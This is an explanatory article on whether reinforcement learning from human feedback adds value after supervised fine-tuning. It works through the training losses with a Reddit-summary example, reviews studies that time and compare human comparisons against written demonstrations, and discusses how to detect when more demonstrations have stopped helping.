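# Is reinforcement learning from human feedback still needed once supervised fine-tuning produces good responses?

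## The two training stages and the question between them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. Developers usually apply it after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate demonstrations, which are example responses written by people or a stronger model. SFT produces a model that answers in a sensible form. RLHF then makes the model more likely to give the kind of answers people choose when they compare two side by side. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as one part of a larger set of techniques called post-training.

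Developers pay annotators to write demonstrations for SFT and to compare responses for RLHF. As SFT improves, the model may come to write about as well as its annotators, which raises the question of why developers should pay for RLHF too. The standard reply is that people can recognize a response that is better than any they could write. Whether this reply holds depends on what each stage does with its data, so it helps to follow a single prompt through both stages.

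### From a pretrained model to a demonstration

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. When Lambert gives the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 405B the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplies George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. The model can produce the answer, but it has not learned from pretraining to stop after answering.

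*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) includes a Reddit post that will serve as the example prompt here. A 20-year-old man writes that he has his first ever date the next day. He will cycle to the beach with a girl he met at a festival, and he is nervous and would like tips. The dataset pairs each post with a short summary by the person who posted it, and his summary will serve as the demonstration. It begins "First date after 3 years in a relationship, going to the beach, terrified", and goes on to ask what to bring and what to do.

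SFT keeps the next-token objective of pretraining and changes the text to which it applies. It minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{demo}}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right].$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a demonstration of $T$ tokens, $y_t$ is its token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ denotes the tokens before it. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses, and $\theta$ denotes its adjustable parameters. $\mathcal{D}_{\text{demo}}$ is the collection of demonstrations, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over it. Logarithms are natural throughout. Training raises the probability the model gives to each demonstration token. A token given a probability of 0.02 adds 3.9 to the loss, while one given 0.5 adds 0.7.

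The beach summary is partly misleading. In the post, the man says he had a girlfriend for three years but that no actual dating happened, and someone who read only the summary would hardly guess that he has never been on a date. SFT raises the probability of the misleading phrase just as it does for the accurate ones. Stiennon and colleagues note more generally that the objective does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice of synonym, and that it trains the model to imitate poor demonstrations along with good ones. Yang, in *Learning from Human Feedback*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, adds that open-ended creative tasks have no single right answer to imitate.

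### From two responses to a reward model

After SFT, the developers sample two or more responses to the same prompt and show them to an annotator. For the beach post, Stiennon and colleagues print one summary from an SFT model, which starts "Going on a date with a girl I met a few days ago", and another from a model of equal size that they had trained further on comparisons: "Going on my first ever date tomorrow, cycling to the beach". In a first round of collection, both candidates would normally come from the SFT model. Suppose an annotator prefers the second summary because it mentions that this is a first date, which matters most to anyone giving advice. The annotator writes nothing and gives no score, so the record holds only the prompt $x$, the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$, with $w$ for winner and $l$ for loser.

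A reward model turns many such records into a scoring rule. It is usually a copy of the SFT model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, $r_\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's own parameters. To connect scores with choices, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired contests:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

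The left side is the probability that an annotator prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$, and $\sigma$ squeezes any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. Chess ratings work the same way, with a gap in Elo points giving the chance that one player beats the other. The reward model trains by making the choices in the comparison data $\mathcal{D}$ as probable as it can:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right].$$

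Suppose the reward model gives the preferred beach summary 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is $\sigma(0.8) \approx 0.69$, and the loss for this pair is $-\log 0.69 \approx 0.37$. If the two scores were swapped, the predicted probability would fall to 0.31 and the loss would rise to 1.17, so a wrong ordering produces a much stronger correction. Adding 100 to both scores would not change the loss. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt, so a reward of 1.2 has no meaning by itself.

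### Training the policy

The last step needs prompts but no annotators. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The usual algorithm has been proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far any single update can move the policy. In the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the goal is

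$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses. In the second, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, normally the SFT model, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log\left[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\right]$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily this difference is penalized. Stiennon and colleagues used 0.05 in their main runs, so a response twenty times as likely under the policy as under the SFT model would lose $0.05 \times \log 20 \approx 0.15$ from its score.

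The penalty is there because the reward model was trained on only a narrow range of text. Its scores become unreliable far from that range, and a policy optimized for them can end up producing bad responses that score highly. The penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single response.

This objective has an exact solution, which says a good deal about the relation between the stages:

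$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}.$$

$Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy is therefore the SFT model with its responses reweighted by reward. In the example the scores differ by 0.8, so with $\beta = 0.5$ the odds of the better summary against the worse one rise by a factor of about 5, and with $\beta = 0.1$ by about 3,000. If the SFT model gives a response zero probability, it stays at zero whatever its reward. In practice, the same holds for responses so rare that the policy never samples them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, calls reinforcement learning "a sculptor, not a source" for this reason. RLHF therefore needs SFT, or something like it, to make good responses likely enough to be sampled.

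### Other uses for the same comparisons

Reinforcement learning is only one way to use a reward model. The simplest alternative is best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ responses from the SFT model, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. This requires no policy training, but every answer takes $n$ responses' worth of computing. Developers can avoid that extra computing at run time by training the model on the kept responses, which is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Stiennon and colleagues give the distance between best-of-n and the SFT model as $\log n - (n-1)/n$. For $n = 64$ the distance is 3.2, compared with 14 for their larger PPO-trained model.

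Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, drops the separate reward model as well. Their derivation starts from the exact solution above and solves it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which nobody can afford. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains contains nothing except the policy and the reference model, so the policy can train on the comparisons directly. Write $s_\theta(x,y)$ for the score that the policy itself implies for a response, which is $\beta$ times the logarithm of $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The DPO loss is then

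$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

This is the reward-model loss, averaged over the same comparisons, with $s_\theta$ in place of the reward model's score. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so both ratios are 1 and the loss for any pair is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. If the policy then doubles the probability of the preferred beach summary and halves that of the rejected one, with $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls to about 0.626. The model generates no text during this training and learns only from pairs that someone has already judged. Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy if annotators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Experiments are needed to show how close each method comes to that policy with limited data.

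### Why researchers turned to comparisons

The method came from robotics and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which behavior was better. With about 700 comparisons per task, simulated robots performed nearly as well as they did with the true reward. The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons and gave more uneven results. A simulated robot also learned to do backflips, which had no obvious reward function, from 900 comparisons collected in under an hour. The researchers wanted a method for tasks where people can recognize good behavior but cannot demonstrate it, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a nonhuman body. They used comparisons instead of numerical ratings because people were far more consistent when comparing clips.

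That argument does not fully apply to language, because anyone who can read a Reddit post can write some sort of summary of it, while nobody can demonstrate a backflip in a robot's body. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) took the first step in applying learning from human preferences to language. They wanted to train models for tasks with too few demonstrations and no good automatic score. They used 5,000 human comparisons for each writing-style task and 60,000 for summarization. The summarizers mostly learned to copy whole sentences, and the team suspected that some annotators were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy.

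Stiennon and colleagues kept the summarization task, supervised their annotators much more closely and collected 64,832 comparisons. They used comparisons because of the defect in the SFT loss described above, that matching human text is a different goal from writing good summaries. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on the comparisons, beat the Reddit users' own summaries 61% of the time, while an SFT model ten times its size did so 43% of the time. However, the RLHF models wrote longer summaries, which explains about a third of the gap between the two methods at the 6.7-billion-parameter size. The two methods also relied on human work of unequal quality. The SFT models imitated summaries that forum users had written quickly and without pay, whereas the comparisons took trained annotators thousands of paid hours. Stiennon and colleagues say they could not afford to collect demonstrations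 with the same effort, so their experiment doesn't show how well SFT would have done with such demonstrations.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI applied the method to the whole range of requests that customers send, and called the resulting model InstructGPT. They argued that predicting the next token of a web page, the objective in pretraining, is different from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts. For 33,000 prompts they ranked between four and nine model responses, and each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairs. PPO then ran on a further 31,000 prompts without human labels. Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, the pretrained model underneath it, 85% of the time. They preferred it to the SFT model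 of the same size 73.4% of the time, and this second comparison is the one that bears on the need for RLHF.

A win rate of 73.4% is a large gain, and annotators who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences. But it doesn't isolate what comparisons add, because the stages also used different prompts. Only 11% of the prompts for SFT came from customers, and contractors wrote the rest. Customers supplied 80% of the prompts for the reward model and all of those for PPO, and the evaluation also used customers' prompts. Some of the gain may come from training on the kind of request used in the evaluation, which a better set of demonstrations could also have provided.

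### Three questions inside one

The question of whether RLHF is needed combines three choices that a developer can make separately. The first is whether to use comparisons or rely entirely on demonstrations. The second is whether to use reinforcement learning, since DPO and best-of-n sampling can use the same comparisons without it. The third is whether people must do the judging. Several training recipes in current use differ on these choices.

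| Recipe | Comparisons? | Reinforcement learning? | Source of the judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | No | No | None; people or a stronger model write demonstrations |
| RLHF, as in InstructGPT | Yes | Yes | People |
| DPO on human choices | Yes | No | People |
| Best-of-n sampling | Yes, for the reward model | No | People |
| RLHF with an AI judge | Yes | Yes | A language model, often with written criteria |
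| Training on verifiable rewards | No | Yes | An automatic check, such as a unit test |

People often quote evidence on one of these questions as if it settled another. *WebGPT* (2021) trained a model to answer questions by browsing the web. Annotators preferred its best-of-64 responses, selected by a reward model, to those of the purely imitating model 68% of the time. Reinforcement learning on the same reward model helped only slightly, and added little on top of best-of-n. The human comparisons used to train the reward model were therefore useful even though reinforcement learning was nearly unnecessary, so it would be misleading to report this result as a failure of RLHF as a whole.

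*What Broke & Why* reports that developers often do the reverse when they train models for reasoning or for work as agents. They skip preference tuning and its human comparisons entirely and go straight to reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. This works where a program can check the result. Lambert describes preference fine-tuning, the general name for training on comparisons by any method, as mostly a matter of style and of preferences that are hard to quantify. A program can't check, for example, whether a letter of condolence strikes the right tone.

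For tasks of that sort, the case for human comparisons after SFT rests on two premises. The first is that comparing responses is easier than writing them. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, state this as a fact about people in many cases, and Rafailov and colleagues say that relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Neither group tests the premise. Researchers also discuss it as the generation–verification gap, the amount by which producing a good response is harder than recognizing one. The second premise is saturation, meaning that beyond some point more demonstrations bring little or no improvement on a stated measure. Meta acted on a belief of this kind when it stopped collecting demonstrations for its Llama 2 chat models.

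Either premise can fail while the other holds. If comparing responses is easier than writing them but SFT has not saturated, collecting more demonstrations may still be more useful than collecting comparisons. If SFT has saturated but annotators judge responses no better than they write them, the comparisons will have the same blind spots as the demonstrations.

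## Do people compare responses more easily than they write them?

The claim that comparing responses is easier than writing them may mean that comparing takes less time, that different people agree more when they compare, or that people can judge responses they couldn't write. If comparing is faster, each label costs less. If people agree more, developers need fewer labels to average out the noise. Only the third claim gives a reason to expect that training on comparisons will make a model write better responses than its annotators could, and it has the least evidence.

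Confidence in comparisons goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. His law of comparative judgment, from 1927, assumes that a person's impression of an item's quality varies a little from one look to the next. If the impressions of responses $A$ and $B$ vary independently around averages $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, with the same standard deviation $s$, then

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{s\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

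where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The Bradley–Terry model makes nearly the same predictions with a slightly different curve. Two equally good responses split people evenly. A gap of one standard deviation gives the better response 76% of the choices, and a gap of three gives it 98%.

Later researchers concluded from Thurstone's work that people compare two items more reliably than they score one alone. But most studies compare two ways of judging rather than judging with writing, so they bear only indirectly on the case for RLHF.

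### When the same people do both

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) ran the most direct test in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. They trained models to summarize novels by splitting each book into passages, summarizing the passages, and then summarizing the summaries. The test used only passages from the opening of each book. The same trained labelers wrote summaries of these passages and chose between pairs of summaries sampled from the model, following the same guidelines on coverage, accuracy and coherence for both tasks. This avoids an imbalance in Stiennon and colleagues' experiment, where people were paid to compare summaries but not to write them.

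Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 6 billion parameters on about 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 demonstrations. For the versions trained on 5,000 and 10,000, they then collected about as many comparisons as demonstrations, trained a reward model and ran a single round of reinforcement learning. The model trained on 5,000 of each did about as well as the one trained on 10,000 demonstrations alone, and the model trained on 10,000 of each clearly beat the one trained on 20,000 demonstrations alone. Adding comparisons therefore helped more than adding a similar number of demonstrations only for the model that started with 10,000 demonstrations.

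However, a comparison took less time than a demonstration. The team estimated that it took 2.5 minutes to read a passage, 4 minutes to write a summary of it and 1.5 minutes to choose between two summaries. Including reading time, a demonstration took 6.5 minutes and a single comparison took 4 minutes, just under 40% less.

The team's better-known figure, that comparisons were three times as fast to collect, also depends on using one reading of a passage for several comparisons. Labelers usually saw three summaries of a passage and judged all three pairs, which lowers the estimate to $2.5/3 + 1.5 \approx 2.3$ minutes per comparison. The measured time was even lower, at 1.8 minutes. The three judgments overlap somewhat, because a labeler who prefers the first summary to the second and the second to the third has mostly settled how the first compares with the third.

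Writers could share a reading too. The team briefly tried collecting several summaries of one passage and gave up because they came out too similar. If it had worked, three summaries per reading would have taken about 4.8 minutes each, and comparing would have been only about twice as fast on the estimated times. In general, with reading time $R$, writing time $W$, choosing time $C$ and $k$ comparisons per reading, the speed advantage is

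$$\frac{R+W}{R/k+C}.$$

The formula shows why no single ratio holds for every task. Labelers needed over 12 hours to read a whole novel and a little over an hour to summarize it. If they had read a novel for only one comparison, comparing summaries instead of writing one would have saved at most about an hour out of thirteen.

Comparisons also have an advantage at the smaller size if we count hours instead of labels. At 6.5 minutes per demonstration and 1.8 per comparison, 10,000 demonstrations take about 1,080 hours, while 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons take about 690. The two models were about equally good, so replacing half the demonstrations with comparisons saved over a third of the labor.

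This is good evidence on speed, for one task and one model size. It is weaker evidence that judging is easier than writing in other ways, since the gain may have come partly from how reinforcement learning uses the labels. It hardly tests whether people can recognize work better than their own, because even the team's largest models wrote summaries of whole books that readers rated well below human ones on average.

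### How long a comparison takes

More recent studies have timed comparisons against other ways of judging. *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recruited 51 practicing lawyers to evaluate AI-written answers to 30 legal tasks. For some tasks the lawyers chose between two answers, and for others they scored each answer on a rubric, a list of specific criteria each worth points. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) asked annotators to choose between two long answers to deliberately difficult questions about a document. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had eight people rate how well captions fit images, or pick the better match of two.

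| Study | Time for one comparison | Time for the other task |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 4.0 minutes alone, 1.8 in sets of three | 6.5 minutes to write a summary |
| Yang and colleagues | 1.92 minutes (median) | 4.73 minutes (median) to score one answer on a rubric |
| CH-Wang and colleagues | 419 seconds | 455 seconds to compare and also mark good and bad passages |
| Minni and colleagues | 9.45 seconds | 10.16 seconds to rate one caption |

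Only Wu's team timed anyone writing, so the other studies cannot confirm or correct the threefold figure. They do show how much the time for a comparison depends on the amount of reading. CH-Wang's annotators took seven minutes per choice, longer than Wu's labelers took to read a passage and summarize it. After that much reading, marking the passages they liked and disliked added only 9% to the time. Minni and colleagues found that comparisons were not significantly faster than ratings, and they point out that comparing two captions means reading twice as much. They cite an earlier study of paintings in which comparisons were faster, taking 10 seconds while ratings took 27.

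Quick comparisons may also be superficial. The lawyers spent under two minutes on a pair of documents that a client might pay hundreds of dollars for, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the time saved may come from shortcuts such as favoring the longer answer.

### Whether people agree with one another

Comparisons remove one source of disagreement, differences in how people use rating scales. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports that when experts made aesthetic judgments on a scale from 1 to 5, their individual averages ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One annotator gave a 1 or a 5 in 10% of cases and another in 81%. Annotators' rankings correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92 when they compared pairs and at 0.71 to 0.87 when they gave scores.

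For text, the gain is less dependable. Researchers usually report agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, asked 60 people per task to judge news summaries. For coherence, alpha was 0.43 when people ranked the summaries and 0.22 when they rated them. For repetition, agreement was higher with rating (0.27) than with ranking (0.18).

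Translation has produced similarly mixed results:

- *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports 0.24 for comparisons and 0.23 for five-point ratings. Adjusting the ratings for each person's average and spread raised them to 0.28, which is above the comparisons.
- In *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020), ratings reached 0.51 and comparisons 0.39 after the researchers had filtered out the least self-consistent raters from the ratings and the most disputed translations from the comparisons.
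- Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, gave professional translators both tasks. Choosing the better translation produced slightly more agreement than marking individual errors, 0.238 against 0.218 from Chinese to English and 0.240 against 0.235 from English to German. It cost about a third less.

Comparisons are more consistent than ratings for some qualities of a text but not for others. Where they are more consistent, some of the advantage comes from people using the rating scale differently, which simple statistics can correct for.

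The 2018 translation study also showed people some items twice. When choosing between pairs, they agreed with their own earlier choices with an alpha of 0.51, far above their agreement with one another. Some of the disagreement between annotators must therefore come from stable differences in what they value, which more careful work will not remove. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) found a consistent habit among trained annotators who compared chatbot responses. Those who often declared ties on helpfulness also tended to declare them on harmlessness, with a correlation of 0.73.

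None of this measures whether comparisons are more consistent than demonstrations. Meta's researchers argued that they are, because annotators' writing varies a lot. That seems likely, but two people can write very different responses that are both good, so variation in writing is not necessarily noise.

### How much information a label carries

Agreement rates give a rough idea of how much a developer learns from each comparison. Suppose that one response in every pair is really better, that annotators pick it with probability $p$, and that they make their mistakes independently. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

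$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}.$$

If they agree on 63% of pairs, each of them is right about 75% of the time. The information in one label, in bits, is then

$$I = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p) \approx 0.2.$$

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so a label from such an annotator contains a fifth as much information as a reliable answer. Published agreement rates fall on both sides of 63%. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people agreed on which of two arguments was more persuasive 56% of the time, while Wu's labelers agreed nearly 80% of the time on summaries of books they had read.

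| Agreement between two annotators | Accuracy of each | Information per label |
|---|---|---|
| 56% | 67% | 0.09 bit |
| 63% | 75% | 0.20 bit |
| 80% | 89% | 0.49 bit |

A demonstration contains far more information than a comparison. If the SFT loss on a 300-token response averages one bit per token, equivalent to giving each token a probability of one half, the response carries 300 bits, as much as about 1,500 comparisons at 0.2 bit each. Wu and colleagues estimate that a comparison carries less than one bit and a demonstration potentially thousands.

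Yet in their experiment, 5,000 comparisons improved the model about as much as 5,000 further demonstrations. This is probably because most of the bits in a demonstration specify wording that hardly affects its quality. A comparison contains very little information, but that information is about which response is better. Bit counts are therefore useful for comparing one set of comparisons with another, but they are a poor guide to how many comparisons can replace a demonstration.

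The calculation also helps in deciding whether several people should judge the same pair. At 75% accuracy, three labels on one pair together carry about 0.46 bit, while one label on each of three pairs carries 0.59 bit in total. Steen and Markert similarly found that, for a fixed budget, judging many summaries once each ranked summarizers more reliably than judging fewer summaries repeatedly.

All these figures depend on the assumption that annotators make mistakes independently. Annotators who share a habit, such as preferring longer answers, will often agree even when they are wrong, so their agreement overstates their accuracy. Where tastes differ, there may be no response that is better for everyone, and treating disagreement as error then understates how well each person judges. A developer who wants one model for all users still has to deal with the disagreement, whatever its cause.

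### What happens when both responses are good

Under Thurstone's formula, the split in people's preferences approaches 50–50 as two responses get closer in quality. Meta's work on Llama 2 shows how steep the decline toward an even split can be. Annotators recorded how much better their preferred response was, and Meta then measured how often its safety reward model scored that response higher, using pairs the model had not trained on.

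| Annotator's description of the preferred response | Accuracy of the safety reward model |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3% |
| Better | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 55.3% |

Random guessing would score 50%. The errors in the table come from a reward model and reflect both its own mistakes and noise in the labels, but Meta also found that annotators agreed less on similar pairs. If annotators were right at the rates in the table, a label on a clear pair would provide about 0.69 bits of information and a label on a near-tie 0.008. A developer would need over 80 near-ties to learn as much as from one clear pair. The share of near-ties also grew from batch to batch as Llama 2 improved, so new labels became less informative.

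Other studies also suggest that people agree less when the items they compare are closer in quality. Minni's raters agreed 95% of the time when the two items were an average of 2.6 points apart on a five-point scale, and 90% when the gap was 1.2. In translation, *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018) reports less agreement than usual in three of four conditions, and partly attributes this to machine output having become hard to tell from a professional's. Steen and Markert's odd result on repetition probably has the same cause. Most of their summaries contained no repetition, so annotators who had to rank them without ties could only do so arbitrarily. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, by contrast, people agreed no more on widely separated pairs of arguments than on close ones. But a language model had measured those gaps, and it may have detected differences that people did not.

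Annotators agreed least when comparing fiction by recent models. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English and psychology compared 60 pairs of short stories. Forty pairs compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, and the rest compared two DeepSeek models. Agreement was barely above chance, with an alpha of 0.07. One annotator chose the reasoning model's story 80% of the time and another 37%. The researchers checked for careless work and concluded that the stories were close in quality and that readers cared about different things.

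A developer whose SFT model already writes well will probably face this problem. Annotators need to be able to declare a tie. Narrower questions can help. The same readers were divided over whether they preferred GPT-5's stories overall (60%, with an interval from 43% to 78%) but fairly clear that these stories stirred more emotion (71%, from 58% to 83%). The developer can also make the two responses in each pair less alike. Meta sampled its two responses from different versions of the model at different levels of randomness, and moved to harder prompts over time.

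A model whose responses are good on average still produces some bad ones. If one response in twenty contains a serious mistake, about one pair in ten will contain one flawed response and one sound one, and annotators can still judge those pairs easily as long as they can see the mistake. For a strong model, much of the value of comparisons may come from these pairs.

### Judging what one could not have written

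Whether annotators can spot a mistake depends largely on what they can check the response against. Someone comparing summaries of the beach post can catch the phrase "First date after 3 years in a relationship" by rereading one line of the post. Someone comparing two answers about a drug interaction without a reference must already know the right answer, and anyone who knows it could have written it. The generation–verification gap is wide in the first case and may be close to zero in the second. *Natural Language Generation* (2025), an overview of the field, states that evaluating generated text is now often as hard as generating it, because so many different responses can be acceptable. It gives no measurements to support this, and most people who claim the opposite don't give any either.

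A proper test needs an outside standard of quality, since annotators who agree may be making the same mistakes. Yang and colleagues came closest to building one. They told Claude Opus 4.6 to write legal answers that were excellent, good or intermediate in six respects, including depth, precision and judgment. When lawyers compared answers, they picked the one intended to be better 66.9% of the time, but when they scored answers with a rubric, they gave it the higher score only 54.2% of the time. Lawyers at every level of experience did better by comparing, though the advantage was smallest among the most senior.

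The answers meant to be better were also usually longer. In 300 further comparisons, the researchers regenerated the weaker answer to reverse which was longer. They estimated that about two thirds of the lawyers' margin over chance was associated with length. Removing that part would lower the lawyers' score from 66.9% to roughly 56%. The lower figure is pessimistic, because thoroughness is part of quality in legal work and makes answers longer. But even the higher figure does not show that the lawyers could recognize better answers than they could write, because the researchers did not ask them to write any.

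Earlier evidence suggests that untrained judges pay more attention to form than to meaning. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), people tried to tell human writing from text by GPT-3 and explained their choices. Of their comments, 47% were about form, such as style, tone and spelling, and 25% were about meaning. Spotting a machine is a different task from judging quality, but in both, people who cannot assess the content of a response seem likely to fall back on its form.

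Comparisons can be useful even if people judge responses no better than they write them. A model's responses to one prompt vary in quality, and annotators need only choose among them. If quality follows a normal distribution, someone who picks the better of two responses 75% of the time gets one about 0.3 standard deviations above the model's mean, on average. The figure is higher if the mistakes fall mainly on close pairs. This gain doesn't depend on how well the annotator writes, but the annotator must keep picking the better response more than half the time as the model improves. Nobody has tested that part of the claim about ability well.

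### A pilot to time both tasks

A team can get a usable answer to this question for its own task with about 24 hours of labor. One workable design uses 12 annotators, 60 prompts from real use, and three responses to each prompt sampled from the current SFT model. Each annotator receives 20 prompts, writes a response to ten of them, and judges all three pairings of the sampled responses for the other ten. Every prompt then has two human-written responses and two independent sets of comparisons. If the annotators work as fast as Wu's labelers, each will need two hours.

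Yang and colleagues assigned tasks by a simple rule worth copying. Each lawyer started with a randomly chosen method and then alternated. Lawyers could skip a subject they did not know, but they had to use the same method on the next task, so they could not avoid the more tedious one. No annotator should both write and judge for the same prompt, since the reading done for the first task would make the second easier.

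The interface should record reading time separately from writing or choosing time, so that the team can use the formula above to calculate how much time sharing a reading would save. The team should also decide in advance how to treat interruptions. CH-Wang and colleagues, for example, dropped times that lay more than 1.5 interquartile ranges from the median. Any rule should keep idle pauses in writing time, because someone who has not typed for a minute may be thinking.

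To measure consistency, annotators should mark each preference as clear, slight or absent, and the team should calculate agreement separately for each category. Two people will judge each of 180 pairs, so an overall agreement rate of 63% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The true uncertainty is larger because each person's judgments are correlated. Steen and Markert showed by simulation that common statistical tests, which ignore this correlation, can produce up to eight times as many false positives as they should. They recommend mixed-effects models, which estimate each annotator's habits along with the difference of interest.

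The test of ability needs two reviewers whose judgment the team trusts more than the annotators'. For every prompt, the reviewers rank the three sampled responses and two demonstrations without knowing who or what wrote them. The team then looks at the pairs of sampled responses that the reviewers ranked above both demonstrations. If annotators chose the reviewers' favorite in well over half of these pairs, they can recognize quality that they did not produce themselves. If they were right on other pairs but near 50% on these, training on their comparisons is unlikely to make the model much better than they are. With 40 such pairs, the standard error is about 8 points, so the test can detect only a large effect. If there are hardly any such pairs, the annotators still write better than the model, and it can probably learn more from their demonstrations.

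## How to tell when more demonstrations have stopped helping

Developers who say that SFT has saturated may mean that the training loss has stopped falling, that the model now writes as well as its annotators, or that its win rate no longer rises with more demonstrations. Any of these can happen without the others. Only the win rate, measured at several dataset sizes, estimates how much another batch of demonstrations would help, and that estimate is misleading if the judges look at the wrong things.

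### Flat loss, parity and a flat win rate

The training loss depends heavily on how many times the model has seen the same demonstrations. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), extending SFT from 3,000 to 4,000 steps cut the loss from about 0.05 to 0.0004, close to memorization, but the model did no better after reinforcement learning. Loss on held-out demonstrations is more informative. In *SignalReasoner* (2026), the training loss fell steadily to about 0.36, while the held-out loss fell from 1.01 to 0.684 and then rose slightly to 0.71.

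When held-out loss stops falling, more passes over the same data won't help, but new data may. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) fine-tuned models on four companies' datasets and found that held-out loss began to rise after about two passes, but tripling the number of fresh examples lowered it in every experiment. *EvoLM* (2025) reports the same contrast for a one-billion-parameter model. Repeating 100,000 examples stopped helping after about eight passes, even on problems like those in training. Raising the number of examples from 50,000 to 400,000, each seen once, kept improving results on those problems.

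Loss is also an imperfect guide to quality. For a fixed model, dataset and recipe, O'Neill and colleagues found that lower held-out loss went with better judged quality, with rank correlations of 0.38 to 0.88 in magnitude. The relation did not hold across model families. Their data were unusually clean, since every demonstration had already passed the task's own evaluation. When ordinary annotators write the demonstrations, part of the loss comes from arbitrary choices of wording that no model could predict.

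Whether a model matches its annotators depends as much on the annotators as on the model. A team whose model matches its current writers could still hire better ones, or collect demonstrations for kinds of prompt that the data lack. A model can also stop improving while it still writes worse than its demonstrations, as happened in one of the long-form writing experiments below.

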